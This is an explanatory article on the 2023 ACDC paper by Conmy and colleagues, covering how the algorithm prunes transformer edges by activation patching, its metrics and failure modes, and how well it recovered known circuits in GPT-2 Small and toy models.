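# Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC): the 2023 paper by Conmy and colleagues

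## Circuits, activation patching and the origin of ACDC

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) is an algorithm for finding which internal connections of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed it for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out what procedure it has learned. By early 2023 they had managed this for a handful of behaviours in small models, mostly by hand and with a good deal of intuition. ACDC automates one laborious part of that work, the search for the parts of the network that matter for a given behaviour.

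### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to it.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add to the vector at each position. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the more of that position's "value" the head copies to the token's position. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 Small, the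 2019 OpenAI model used in several of the ACDC experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

As a review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* notes, the residual stream is only a sum, and nothing in the architecture processes it between layers. The input to a head in layer 9 is therefore the token's encoding plus the output of every head and MLP in layers 0 to 8. The output of a head in layer 2 is a separate term in that sum, whether or not layers 3 to 8 used it. Each layer rescales the sum before using it, but all the terms remain. So a component in layer 2 has a direct connection to one in layer 9, and researchers can study that connection separately from the routes through the layers between.

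This gives 32,923 connections, the figure in the last version of the paper. A head in layer *l*, counting from zero, can receive input from 1 + 13*l* sources: the token encoding, 12*l* earlier heads and *l* earlier MLPs. Conmy and colleagues usually treat the query, key and value of a head as three separate inputs, so the 144 heads together receive 31,320 connections. The MLPs receive another 1,014 and the final output 157. Each head also has three internal links, from its query, key and value to its output, which add 432.

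A model's computational graph represents its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that produces most of a particular behaviour. "Most" is deliberately loose, and much of the later argument about ACDC concerns how to measure how much of the behaviour a circuit produces.

### Patching one value at a time

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store ..." with "John". To do this, it must represent somewhere that "Mary" has appeared twice and "John" once.

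To find out where, researchers write a second prompt, called the corrupted input, that resembles the first but lacks the feature that triggers the behaviour. For IOI, it has three different names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store ...". The grammar and setting are the same, but no name repeats, so nothing singles out one person as the recipient.

Activation patching combines the two. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its internal values, then runs it on the original prompt and overwrites one internal value with the stored one. If the model still predicts "John" with the same confidence, that value carried little that the task needed. If the prediction collapses, the value mattered. (Some researchers overwrite with zero instead. That is a blunter intervention, since it also wipes out whatever the component contributes to ordinary English sentences.)

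Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it, while patching an edge changes only what one of those components receives. ACDC patches individual edges. To test a candidate circuit, the researcher patches every edge outside it at once and measures faithfulness, which is how closely the output matches that of the intact model.

Two measures of how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behavior are common in this literature. One is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "John" minus "Mary". Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a logit difference of *d* means that the model gives "John" about *e*^*d* times the probability of "Mary". In the last version of the paper, Conmy and colleagues report an average logit difference of 4.11 for GPT-2 Small on this task, or odds of roughly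 60 to 1. The circuit that earlier researchers had described by hand scored 3.24, or roughly 26 to 1.

The other measure is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares the two sets of predictions as a whole. If the full model gives each possible next token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, and the subgraph gives it *q*ᵢ, then

KL = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The full model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the subgraph assigns 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069, which is about 0.037. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

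The two measures can disagree about which subgraph is better. Another subgraph might give the right answer a probability of 0.97 and the wrong answer 0.03. Its logit difference is 3.5, against 2.2 for the full model, so a search for the largest logit difference would select it over the full model. Its KL divergence is 0.053, worse than the first subgraph's, because its output is further from the model's, even though the change favors the right answer. KL divergence also needs no list of right and wrong answers, so it applies to any next-token prediction. Conmy and colleagues made it their default for both reasons.

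### Three steps by hand

In part of the paper, Conmy and colleagues describe how interpretability researchers were already finding circuits. They saw the same workflow in each earlier case and set it out in three steps.

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric that measures it.
2. Choose the units, meaning the level of detail at which to draw the computational graph.
3. Patch repeatedly, usually working back from the output, to find the edges that matter.

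ACDC automates the third step. The researcher still does the first two, which limit what any search can find. The choice of units is one example. When Stefan Heimersheim, later one of the ACDC paper's authors, and Jett Janiak studied how a small model completes Python documentation, they found one attention head doing two different jobs at two different positions in the text. ACDC could not separate the two jobs when run on a graph that treated each head as the same unit at every position. A finer graph would have allowed this but taken more computing time. Conmy and colleagues did split the graph by position for their experiment on gendered pronouns, and in the paper's April version it had 96,250 connections.

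People also still have to interpret the circuit, because ACDC returns a list of edges without explaining what information passes along them. For IOI, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt provided that explanation in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). They traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads and sorted these into classes by function. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. The "S-inhibition heads" use that information to steer the later "name mover heads" away from the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. An automatic search might have saved the group much of the patching, but they would still have had to work out what the heads did.

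### From a prototype to the paper

ACDC grew directly out of the IOI project. Soon after finishing it, Conmy wrote *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*, which describes a first attempt to generalise the approach. He worked on this with Haoxing Du at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley. The write-up is informal, and Conmy cautions that it covers scattered early progress. In one example, the model has to name the current month from a prompt in which last month was February. The metric is the logit for "March" minus the logit for "February", and the baseline prompts have a similar structure but never mention months.

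The prototype built its circuit up from a single node, the model's output at the last token. It patched each direct connection into that node from earlier heads and MLPs. It kept a connection if patching it changed the logit difference by more than a set threshold, then repeated the procedure on the component at the other end of each connection it kept. On IOI, with the threshold at a 7% change, it recovered name mover heads, an S-inhibition head and a pair of heads that detect repetition. The published algorithm instead starts from the full graph and deletes edges.

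Conmy already saw a weakness in judging connections one at a time. If five attention heads each add 1 to the output and the threshold is 2, no single head passes, so the search returns an empty circuit even though the five together produce the whole effect. In Conmy's words, such failures occur when behaviour is "distributed, not sparse". Conmy also doubted that a single head was always the right unit, since several heads do the same job in the IOI task and a person would naturally group them.

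Other people were using ACDC by January 2023. Chris Mathwin and colleagues used it to look for the circuit behind gendered pronouns, in a project for a weekend research hackathon that Alignment Jam (2023) ran from 20 to 23 January.

That same winter Redwood Research ran REMIX, a month-long programme in which a large group of researchers tried to explain model behaviours in parallel. Conmy and colleagues say its support made their paper possible, and they credit Nate Thomas with the name ACDC. Conmy had no institutional affiliation for the paper, according to course notes by Atkinson and Prakash, *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2024), and later became a research engineer at Google DeepMind.

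Shlegeris, who worked at Redwood, had a worry about REMIX that also applies to ACDC. Researchers had picked behaviours such as IOI because they looked easy to explain, a practice Shlegeris called "streetlight interpretability". In early work on how a model chooses between "is" and "was", Redwood had found a huge number of small effects and no tidy mechanism, and Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical. If so, Conmy's puzzle about five heads is less contrived than it appears, and success on IOI is weak evidence about behaviours that weren't chosen for their neatness.

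### The debt to causal scrubbing

REMIX used a method that Redwood Research had developed for checking explanations, and ACDC borrows the method's central idea. *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the observation that any explanation of a network implies that some of its internal values are interchangeable. If a head only registers whether a name has occurred before, then its output on one prompt with a repeated name should work equally well on another such prompt. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the explanation permits and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. If it changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Redwood Research describes the method as able to reject hypotheses but not to confirm them.

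Causal scrubbing needs someone to supply the hypothesis it tests, whereas ACDC generates hypotheses itself. Each time ACDC tries deleting an edge, it is in effect running a small scrubbing test of the hypothesis that the edge does not matter. In an appendix to the last version, Conmy and colleagues explain that the search is feasible only because it is limited to a narrow class of hypotheses, in which a path through the model either matters or does not. ACDC cannot generate the hypothesis that a head carries one particular fact and nothing else, although causal scrubbing can test claims of that kind.

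The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Causal scrubbing may need a separate computation for each path through the graph, and the number of paths grows exponentially as the graph branches. ACDC runs one quick test for each edge it considers, but GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of edges. Conmy and colleagues see the methods as complementary, with ACDC used for a coarse first search and causal scrubbing used to examine the result.

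### Four versions

Conmy and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 28 April 2023 and uploaded new versions on 4 July, 7 October and 28 October that year. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. The text changed a great deal between versions, so a figure in one may be missing from another.

The April version covered five kinds of test:

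- Toy transformers that a compiler had built from a written program, so that the correct circuit was known in advance.
- Induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text meets "A" again and predicts "B".
- Python docstrings, where a small model predicts the next variable name in a function's documentation.
- Indirect objects in GPT-2 Small.
- Gendered pronouns in GPT-2 Small, with prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he".

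The paper's July revision added Greater-Than, the task behind the best-known result in its abstract. GPT-2 Small is given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to 17__, and has to favour two-digit endings above 32. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Variengien released their manual analysis of the circuit for this task days after the April posting. This gave Conmy and colleagues another published circuit in GPT-2 Small to check their algorithm against.

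## How ACDC decides which connections to remove

Once a researcher has chosen a behaviour, a set of prompts and a computational graph, ACDC searches for a good subgraph in a single pass through the graph. It uses a greedy search, which means it tests each edge in turn, deletes it if the damage is small enough, and never revisits the choice. Trying every subgraph would be infeasible. Each of the 32,923 edges in GPT-2 Small can be in or out, so the number of possible subgraphs has 9,911 digits.

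### The algorithm line by line

ACDC takes the full graph G, the prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ. H is the current subgraph, and D(G‖H) is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the subgraph's, averaged over the prompts. Conmy and colleagues give the procedure as follows.

1. Set H equal to G, so that every edge is in place.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes that feed it.
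3. Take the next node *v* in that order.
4. Take the next edge that enters *v*, from some earlier node *w*.
5. Form H_new, which is H without that edge. On each prompt, *v* now receives the value that *w* had on the corrupted prompt.
6. If D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ, replace H with H_new. Otherwise leave H alone.
7. When no edges remain to test, return H.

A deleted edge carries its corrupted value for the rest of the run, so ACDC tests each later edge in a network altered by the earlier deletions. Working backwards from the output also saves effort. By the time ACDC reaches a node, it has decided which of the node's outgoing edges to keep. If it kept none, the node can't affect the output, and ACDC can remove all its incoming edges too.

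D in line 6 is an average over prompts, so an edge that matters a great deal on a few prompts may look unimportant. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts for the indirect object task. If removing an edge raises the divergence by 1 on one of those prompts and doesn't change it on the rest, the average rises by only 0.02.

The test also depends on what the corrupted prompts change. In the compiled toy transformers, the corrupted inputs initially kept the same position information as the original inputs, so any component that depended only on position had the same value on both. ACDC missed those components until Conmy and colleagues randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs as well.

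### A worked run

In this hypothetical example, τ is 0.0575, the threshold that produced the main indirect-object circuit in the paper. Only two next tokens are possible, and the full model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The search tests three edges in the order A, B, C.

| Edge tested | Output without it | KL divergence from full model | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.011 | deleted |
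| B | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.026 | deleted |
| C | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.331 | kept |

The row for B starts from the network without A, and removing B raises the divergence from 0.011 to 0.037. The row for C starts from the network without A or B. Since C stays, the finished subgraph predicts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, with a divergence of 0.037.

The threshold τ limits how much the divergence can rise at each step, but the total rise after *n* deletions can be anything up to *n* times τ. This bound is too loose to be useful for a real circuit. In the last version of the paper, a run on the docstring task with τ = 0.095 deleted 1,343 of 1,377 edges, so the rule guaranteed only a divergence below about 128. The actual divergence was 1.2, nearly 13 times the threshold. A second run with τ = 0.005 ended at 0.33, 66 times its threshold. Researchers therefore can't predict from τ how faithful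 the circuit will be, and have to run the search and measure the result.

A search can instead limit the total change in the output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search that checks whether the output of the whole candidate circuit stays within a fixed tolerance for a continuous range of values in the components outside the circuit.

### Small effects that add up

The published rule has the same problem as the prototype with Conmy's toy example, in which five attention heads each add 1 to the output. Suppose a threshold of 2 is applied directly to the output. Deleting the first head lowers the output from 5 to 4, a fall of 1, so the search removes it. Deleting the second lowers it from 4 to 3, again a fall of 1, and the search continues this way until it has removed all five heads and the output is 0. A rule that compared each candidate with the full model would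 stop after one deletion, because a second would bring the total fall to 2.

KL divergence reduces the problem because it rises slowly near the full model's predictions and faster further away. Suppose the five heads together produce a logit difference of 5 between two possible tokens, and τ is again 0.0575. Deleting one head raises the divergence by 0.005 and deleting a second raises it by 0.024, but deleting a third would raise it by 0.072, which exceeds τ. ACDC therefore deletes two heads and keeps three, so the circuit is no longer empty, but the choice of which three to keep is arbitrary because all five heads are identical.

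If fifty heads each add 0.1 to produce the same logit difference, ACDC removes all fifty, because no single deletion raises the divergence by as much as 0.05. The remaining subgraph gives each of the two tokens a probability of 0.5, and its divergence is 0.65, more than eleven times the threshold. Redwood's early work on "is" and "was" suggests that this failure is a practical concern.

### Redundant inputs

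ACDC can also delete an edge because another edge does the same job. Conmy and colleagues demonstrate this with an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1. A network can build one out of ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*).

ACDC keeps only one of the two inputs to an OR gate such as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*). When both inputs are 1, ReLU receives −1 and the output is 1. If ACDC first sets *x* to 0, ReLU receives 0 and the output is still 1, so ACDC deletes the edge from *x* and leaves its value at 0. When ACDC then sets *y* to 0 as well, ReLU receives 1 and the output drops to 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from *y*. If it had tested *y* first, it would have kept the edge from *x* instead. With an AND gate, such as ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), ACDC keeps both edges in either order because setting either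 input to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

Conmy and colleagues built an OR gate as a one-layer transformer with two heads, and ACDC returned only one of them. A method that scores heads by gradients returned neither, because when both inputs are on, a slight change in either one doesn't affect the output.

Similarly, when researchers knock out a name mover head in a trained model's indirect-object circuit, a "backup" head that normally contributes little takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest thinking of such pairs as OR gates. They cite a finding that the backup makes up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice, so a search is less likely to go wrong on a real pair of heads than on the idealised gate.

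Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that patching in the opposite direction reverses the problem. If a researcher starts from the corrupted run and restores original values one at a time, restoring either input of an OR gate brings the output back, so patching identifies both inputs, but restoring only one input of an AND gate has no effect.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ACDC on GPT-2 Small in both directions and classed an edge as part of an OR gate if it turned up only when they restored values. On the indirect-object task, the edges entering an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as one would expect if the heads back each other up. AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

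They then removed each circuit from the model and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Removing a circuit found in both directions reduced the behaviour more than removing a standard one with the same number of edges, so the standard circuit had missed parts of the model that contribute to the behaviour. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful when run on their own. A good faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that ACDC has found every input to an OR gate.

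### Heads that lower the right answer's score

Some attention heads consistently make the right answer less likely. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, "negative name mover heads" lower the score of the name that the other name movers raise. Whether ACDC keeps these heads depends on the metric it uses.

Using a different error measure F with ACDC requires changing only the condition in line 6, to F(H_new) − F(H) < τ. If higher scores are better, as with the logit difference, F is the negative of the score. An appendix to the paper's last version prints the general rule with the two terms swapped. Taken literally, the swapped rule would delete every edge whose removal increases the error.

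When ACDC measures error by the logit difference, it removes negative heads at any threshold above zero, because removing one raises the logit difference and so lowers the error. KL divergence can lead ACDC to keep such a head, because it also increases when the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. Suppose removing a negative head changes the output probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.97 and 0.03. The divergence rises by 0.053, so ACDC keeps the head at τ = 0.05 but removes it at τ = 0.0575.

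Earlier deletions can remove even this protection. In the worked run, deleting A and B left the subgraph less confident than the model, at 0.8 and 0.2. If removing the same negative head at that point again adds about 1.3 to the logit difference, the output moves to 0.935 and 0.065, and the divergence drops from 0.037 to 0.009. ACDC would then delete the head at any threshold, because its removal offsets the confidence lost with A and B. In the experiments reported in the paper's last version, the negative name movers appeared under KL divergence only after Conmy and colleagues lowered τ to 0.00398, and they never appeared under logit difference.

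Heimersheim and Nanda call negative components "an unsolved problem" for judging circuits in general. A circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can look complete because it matches the full model's score.

### Why the authors prefer KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence mainly because a search for a high logit difference can overshoot the full model. In the April version, they report trying to maximise logit difference with Subnetwork Probing, a competing method that learns which components to switch off. The resulting subgraphs had logit differences as high as 20, or odds of about 485 million to 1 in favour of the right name, and did not resemble the known circuit. ACDC never went above 7 in their runs, which is still well above the 4.11 that the last version gives for the full model.

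Conmy and colleagues found that an obvious fix, rewarding a subgraph for matching the model's logit difference by using |F(H) − F(G)| as the error, was unstable. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the subgraph's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0. Whenever it was above the model's, ACDC would discard helpful components that it would have kept if the subgraph's logit difference had been below the model's, so different runs gave inconsistent results.

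Conmy and colleagues also considered keeping any edge whose removal changes the logit difference by more than τ, up or down. This should in principle retain negative heads, but the search would no longer optimize any quantity that a researcher could measure on the finished circuit. In April they concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed metric they had tried, but conceded that they had little empirical justification for recommending it.

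Heimersheim, who co-wrote the paper, later took a different view. For patching in general, he and Nanda trust logit difference the most when metrics disagree. It is roughly a sum of what each component contributes, so a head that adds 1 scores 1 regardless of what else the researcher has patched. It also ignores components that raise the logits of both names equally, such as those that only detect that a name should come next. KL divergence picks up those components, along with much other variation that the researcher may not care about.

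Both preferences can be right for their own purposes. Someone who patches one head and measures the effect isn't selecting for a high score, but ACDC uses a single metric to make thousands of choices. If that metric is logit difference, ACDC will favour any deletion that raises it.

### The order of testing

Each test depends on the deletions before it, so a different order can give a different circuit, even without an OR gate. In the worked run, removing A and removing B each lowered the probability of the right answer by five percentage points, but removing B raised the divergence more than twice as much because it came second. With τ = 0.02, ACDC would have removed A and kept B. If it had tested B first, and the two edges' effects on the logit difference were additive, it would have removed B and kept A.

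Algorithm 1 partly fixes the order of the nodes but leaves open the order of the edges that enter each one. By default, Conmy and colleagues went from later layers to earlier ones. For the induction task, they also found that going through a layer's heads in increasing order of index was important for good results, even though a head's index is only a label, unrelated to what the head does. The April version lists the order among the method's main limitations, describing it as hard to tune.

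Chen and colleagues measured how much the circuits vary by extracting 30 circuits under different random seeds and counting the edges on which each pair disagreed. On the indirect-object task, pairs of standard ACDC circuits with 1,000 edges disagreed on about 22 more edges, on average, than pairs found by patching in both directions. The difference was 3.4 edges for circuits of 100 edges and 127 for circuits of 5,000. These are small fractions of each circuit, but they include only the variation that patching in both directions removes.

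### What a search costs

ACDC runs the model about once over the whole set of prompts for each edge it tests. It must run these tests one at a time, because each test starts from the result of the previous one.

The main indirect-object run in the last version took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. In that run, Conmy and colleagues treated each head's query, key and value as a single input, which reduced the graph from 32,923 edges to about 11,600. Larger experiments that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. A low threshold slows the search because more nodes stay connected to the output, and ACDC has to test all of their incoming edges. Conmy and colleagues did not expect such large circuits to matter much in practice, but needed them to plot how ACDC performs across the full range of thresholds.

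The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 20 heads and about 813,000 edges, 25 times as many as GPT-2 Small when counted the same way. Each run of the larger model is also slower. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 to find the circuit for a single indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 Large.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, sped up each run by reducing the numerical precision of the calculations from 32 bits to 8. Doing this everywhere ruined the search, because the smallest step in their 8-bit format is about 0.016, and many edges have smaller effects than that. They therefore kept full precision for the attention head under test and lowered it elsewhere. This cut ACDC's running time by up to 80% and its memory use by up to 30%, but the number of runs stayed the same. Syed, Rager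 and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided the separate runs by using gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once.

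## Which known circuits ACDC recovered

To check whether ACDC keeps the right edges, Conmy and colleagues ran it on behaviours for which researchers had already described a circuit. They treated each of these circuits, called the reference circuit, as the correct answer. ACDC makes an error when it deletes an edge that is in the reference circuit or keeps one that is not.

The true positive rate is the share of reference edges that ACDC keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Both tend to rise as the threshold τ falls, because ACDC removes fewer edges. Conmy and colleagues ran the search at many thresholds, plotted one rate against the other and measured the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means perfect recovery, and random guessing would score 0.5.

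An AUC can look good even when the circuits contain many wrong edges, because almost all of GPT-2 Small's edges lie outside any reference circuit. In the indirect object identification task, the reference circuit contains 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges. A search with a 5% false positive rate would keep about 1,600 edges that don't belong to the circuit, which is more than the circuit contains.

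### Indirect objects

In the paper's last version, all the prompts in the main indirect-object run followed the "When John and Mary went to the store" template. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC found a circuit with nine attention heads. All nine are among the 26 that Kevin Wang's group had found by hand, but ACDC missed the other 17.

Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves about which nine heads these are. In one passage of the appendix, they list three classes: name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous token heads, which pass information from each token to the one after it. In the next passage, they write that the same circuit has no previous token heads and that ACDC finds them only at a lower threshold.

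At that lower threshold, 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges. The resulting circuit included the previous token heads and the negative name movers, but also many heads that the manual study had not documented, such as 9.2 and 11.11 (layer 9, head 2 and layer 11, head 11, counting from zero). Even if all 443 edges were in the reference circuit, ACDC would have missed 57% of its edges. So neither threshold recovered the whole circuit without adding undocumented heads.

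Other search methods have similar trouble with this circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of method and metric each found a different, incomplete set of the circuit's heads.

### Greater-Than

The abstract highlights the result for Greater-Than, the task of completing a year. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in the full graph. All 68 were among the 262 edges in the reference circuit, and together they covered all five of its component types. A random choice of 68 edges would include, on average, fewer than one edge from the reference circuit.

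Greater-Than is also the cleanest of the three tests on trained language models, because none of ACDC's authors wrote the original study and it came out after they had first posted the algorithm. Conmy had worked on the manual study of indirect objects, and Heimersheim on the one of docstrings.

The 68 edges make up only 26% of the reference circuit. ACDC found a path through every stage of the computation, from the first MLP through attention heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs, but it missed most of the parallel connections.

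The result also depends on a favourable choice of threshold. For this run Conmy and colleagues set τ to 0.01585 and replaced KL divergence with the task's own metric, the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. Over all thresholds, ACDC's AUC with that metric was 0.461, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the chosen threshold, ACDC found a quarter of the reference edges and no others. A straight line from that point on the ROC curve to the point where ACDC keeps every edge would give an AUC of 0.63, so the actual curve must run well below that line for much of its length. A researcher without a reference circuit could not have known that 0.01585 was a good threshold.

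On Greater-Than, ACDC's AUC was 0.853 with KL divergence, the metric the paper recommends. ACDC therefore ranked this task's edges far better with KL divergence than with the metric used for the headline figure.

### Python docstrings

The docstring task uses a much smaller model, with four layers of attention heads, no MLPs and 1,377 edges. ACDC's circuit at τ = 0.095 has 34 edges, compared with 37 in the reference circuit.

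The two circuits share five heads: 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. ACDC also found head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had later added to their own circuit because it improved performance. It missed head 1.2, which they considered helpful but not essential. The manual circuit also included heads 0.2 and 0.4, but Conmy and colleagues say these don't matter on the prompts used. In the abstract of the April version, Conmy and colleagues claimed that ACDC found 6 of 7 heads, which fits if the count includes 1.0 and leaves out 0.2 and 0.4.

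By the standard of matching the answer key, this is a success. But neither circuit does the task. The last version gives these results, where the logit difference compares the right variable name with the highest-scoring wrong one:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
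| ACDC, logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| All connections among the manual study's 8 heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |

A score of −1.7 means the best wrong name is on average about five times as probable as the right one. The April version of the paper, whose figures differ somewhat, also reports accuracy. The full model put the right name first on 64% of prompts, ACDC's 34-edge circuit did so on 12%, and a 26-edge version of the manual circuit did so on none. Picking one of the six candidate names at random would be right on about 17%.

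The larger circuits work much better. ACDC's 98-edge circuit nearly matches the full model's logit difference and includes head 1.2. It also beats the 464-edge manual circuit on both measures, with 79% fewer edges. The 98-edge circuit is clearly better than the 34-edge one for reproducing the model's behavior, but most of its edges are not in the reference circuit, so Conmy and colleagues count them as errors when computing the AUC.

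### Compiled models and the choice of patch

Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two toy transformers from a compiler called Tracr, whose correct circuits they knew in advance. One model computes, at each position in a sequence, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list. Neither model outputs probabilities, so the researchers measured the distance between the correct output and the subgraph's output instead of KL divergence.

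ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, with an AUC of 1, when it replaced deleted edges with zeros. It did poorly when it used values from corrupted inputs, which is its default. The figures below are ACDC's AUCs from the third version of the paper, dated 7 October 2023.

| Task | KL, corrupted | KL, zeros | Task metric, corrupted | Task metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings | 0.434 | 0.585 | 0.972 | 0.816 |
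| Greater-Than | 0.883 | 0.276 | 0.461 | 0.159 |
| Indirect objects | 0.868 | 0.226 | 0.589 | 0.403 |
| Compiled: proportion | – | – | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Compiled: reversal | – | – | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost all the weights and internal values in a compiled model are already zero, so setting an unused edge to zero changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues call the result unsurprising. In the trained models, setting edges to zero usually made recovery worse, and on the Greater-Than and indirect object tasks it lowered ACDC's score from good to well below chance.

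Conmy and colleagues found a further problem with zero patching when they ran the search on "reset networks". To make these, they shuffled the weights inside each layer's attention heads and the bias terms of each MLP, which destroys the behaviour but keeps the typical size of the internal values about the same. A reset network has no circuit for the task, so any circuit the search finds there is false. Zero patching made such false circuits easier to find. They concluded that researchers should generally avoid it, although ACDC achieved its only perfect scores with zero patching.

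The table also shows that the metric matters a lot and that no single setting worked on all five tasks. Switching from KL divergence to the task's own metric lowered ACDC's AUC by 0.42 on Greater-Than and 0.28 on indirect objects. On docstrings in that version, the same switch more than doubled the score.

### Against two older methods

Conmy and colleagues adapted two existing methods to compare with ACDC. One was Subnetwork Probing (SP), which Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush published in 2021. SP gives each component a weight between 0 and 1. In the adapted version, a weight of 1 keeps the component's value, a weight of 0 replaces it with the corrupted value, and a weight in between blends the two. SP adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent, with a penalty for each component that stays on, so a larger penalty gives a smaller circuit. The original method also trained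 a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal values, but Conmy and colleagues left it out because ACDC has no equivalent.

The other method, Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), comes from a 2019 study by Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig on removing unneeded attention heads. It scores a component *C* as the average over prompts of

|(*C*(*x*) − *C*(*x*′)) · ∂*F*/∂*C*|,

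where *x* is the original prompt, *x*′ is the corrupted one and *F* is the error measure. The first factor is how far patching would move the component's output, and the second is how fast the error changes as the output moves. HISP then keeps the *k* components with the highest scores. It needs no separate run for each component, so it is much faster than ACDC.

SP and HISP select nodes, while ACDC selects edges. To compare them, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two kept nodes as part of the circuit. This puts SP and HISP at a disadvantage, since neither can remove an individual edge while keeping both of its nodes. They therefore also scored the methods on nodes and found broadly similar results.

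The ranking of the methods changed between versions of the paper. In the third version, SP had the best average AUC over the five tasks at 0.692, followed by ACDC at 0.596 and HISP at 0.407. Conmy and colleagues then reported on the paper's arXiv page that a bug was behind HISP's low score. In the last version, posted three weeks after the third, the averages come to about 0.72 for ACDC, 0.71 for HISP and 0.66 for SP. Most of ACDC's gain came from the docstring task, where its AUC with KL divergence rose from 0.434 to 0.982. A year later, Atkinson and Prakash's course notes still gave the third version's averages for ACDC and SP, and described ACDC's docstring result as poor.

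In the paper's last version, ACDC with KL divergence ranks first on all three language tasks, scoring 0.982 on docstrings, 0.853 on Greater-Than and 0.869 on indirect objects. HISP's average is nearly as high as ACDC's only because ACDC did badly on the compiled models, where its two scores average about 0.45. Conmy and colleagues also write that ACDC came first on list reversal, but it does not rank first in their table. ACDC seems to have led on trained language models with its recommended metric, but had no clear lead elsewhere. It soon lost that lead when Syed and colleagues reported a higher average AUC with their gradient method.

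Conmy and colleagues tested induction in a two-layer model with 305 edges, using a comparison that doesn't require a known correct circuit. They plotted each subgraph's KL divergence against its number of edges, then counted how many of the best subgraphs each method produced. A subgraph was among the best if no other was both smaller and closer to the full model. In the April version, ACDC produced 15 of the 19 best subgraphs with zero patching. With corrupted inputs, ACDC and SP each produced 9 of 21. ACDC's induction circuits included the heads that earlier work had identified, along with other components of unclear purpose.

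The other comparison used reset networks. Atkinson and Prakash point out that SP and HISP appeared to find low-error circuits in these scrambled networks, while ACDC did not. This suggests that ACDC is less likely to return a convincing circuit where none exists, which matters to researchers studying a behaviour that nobody has explained.

### How reliable the answer keys are

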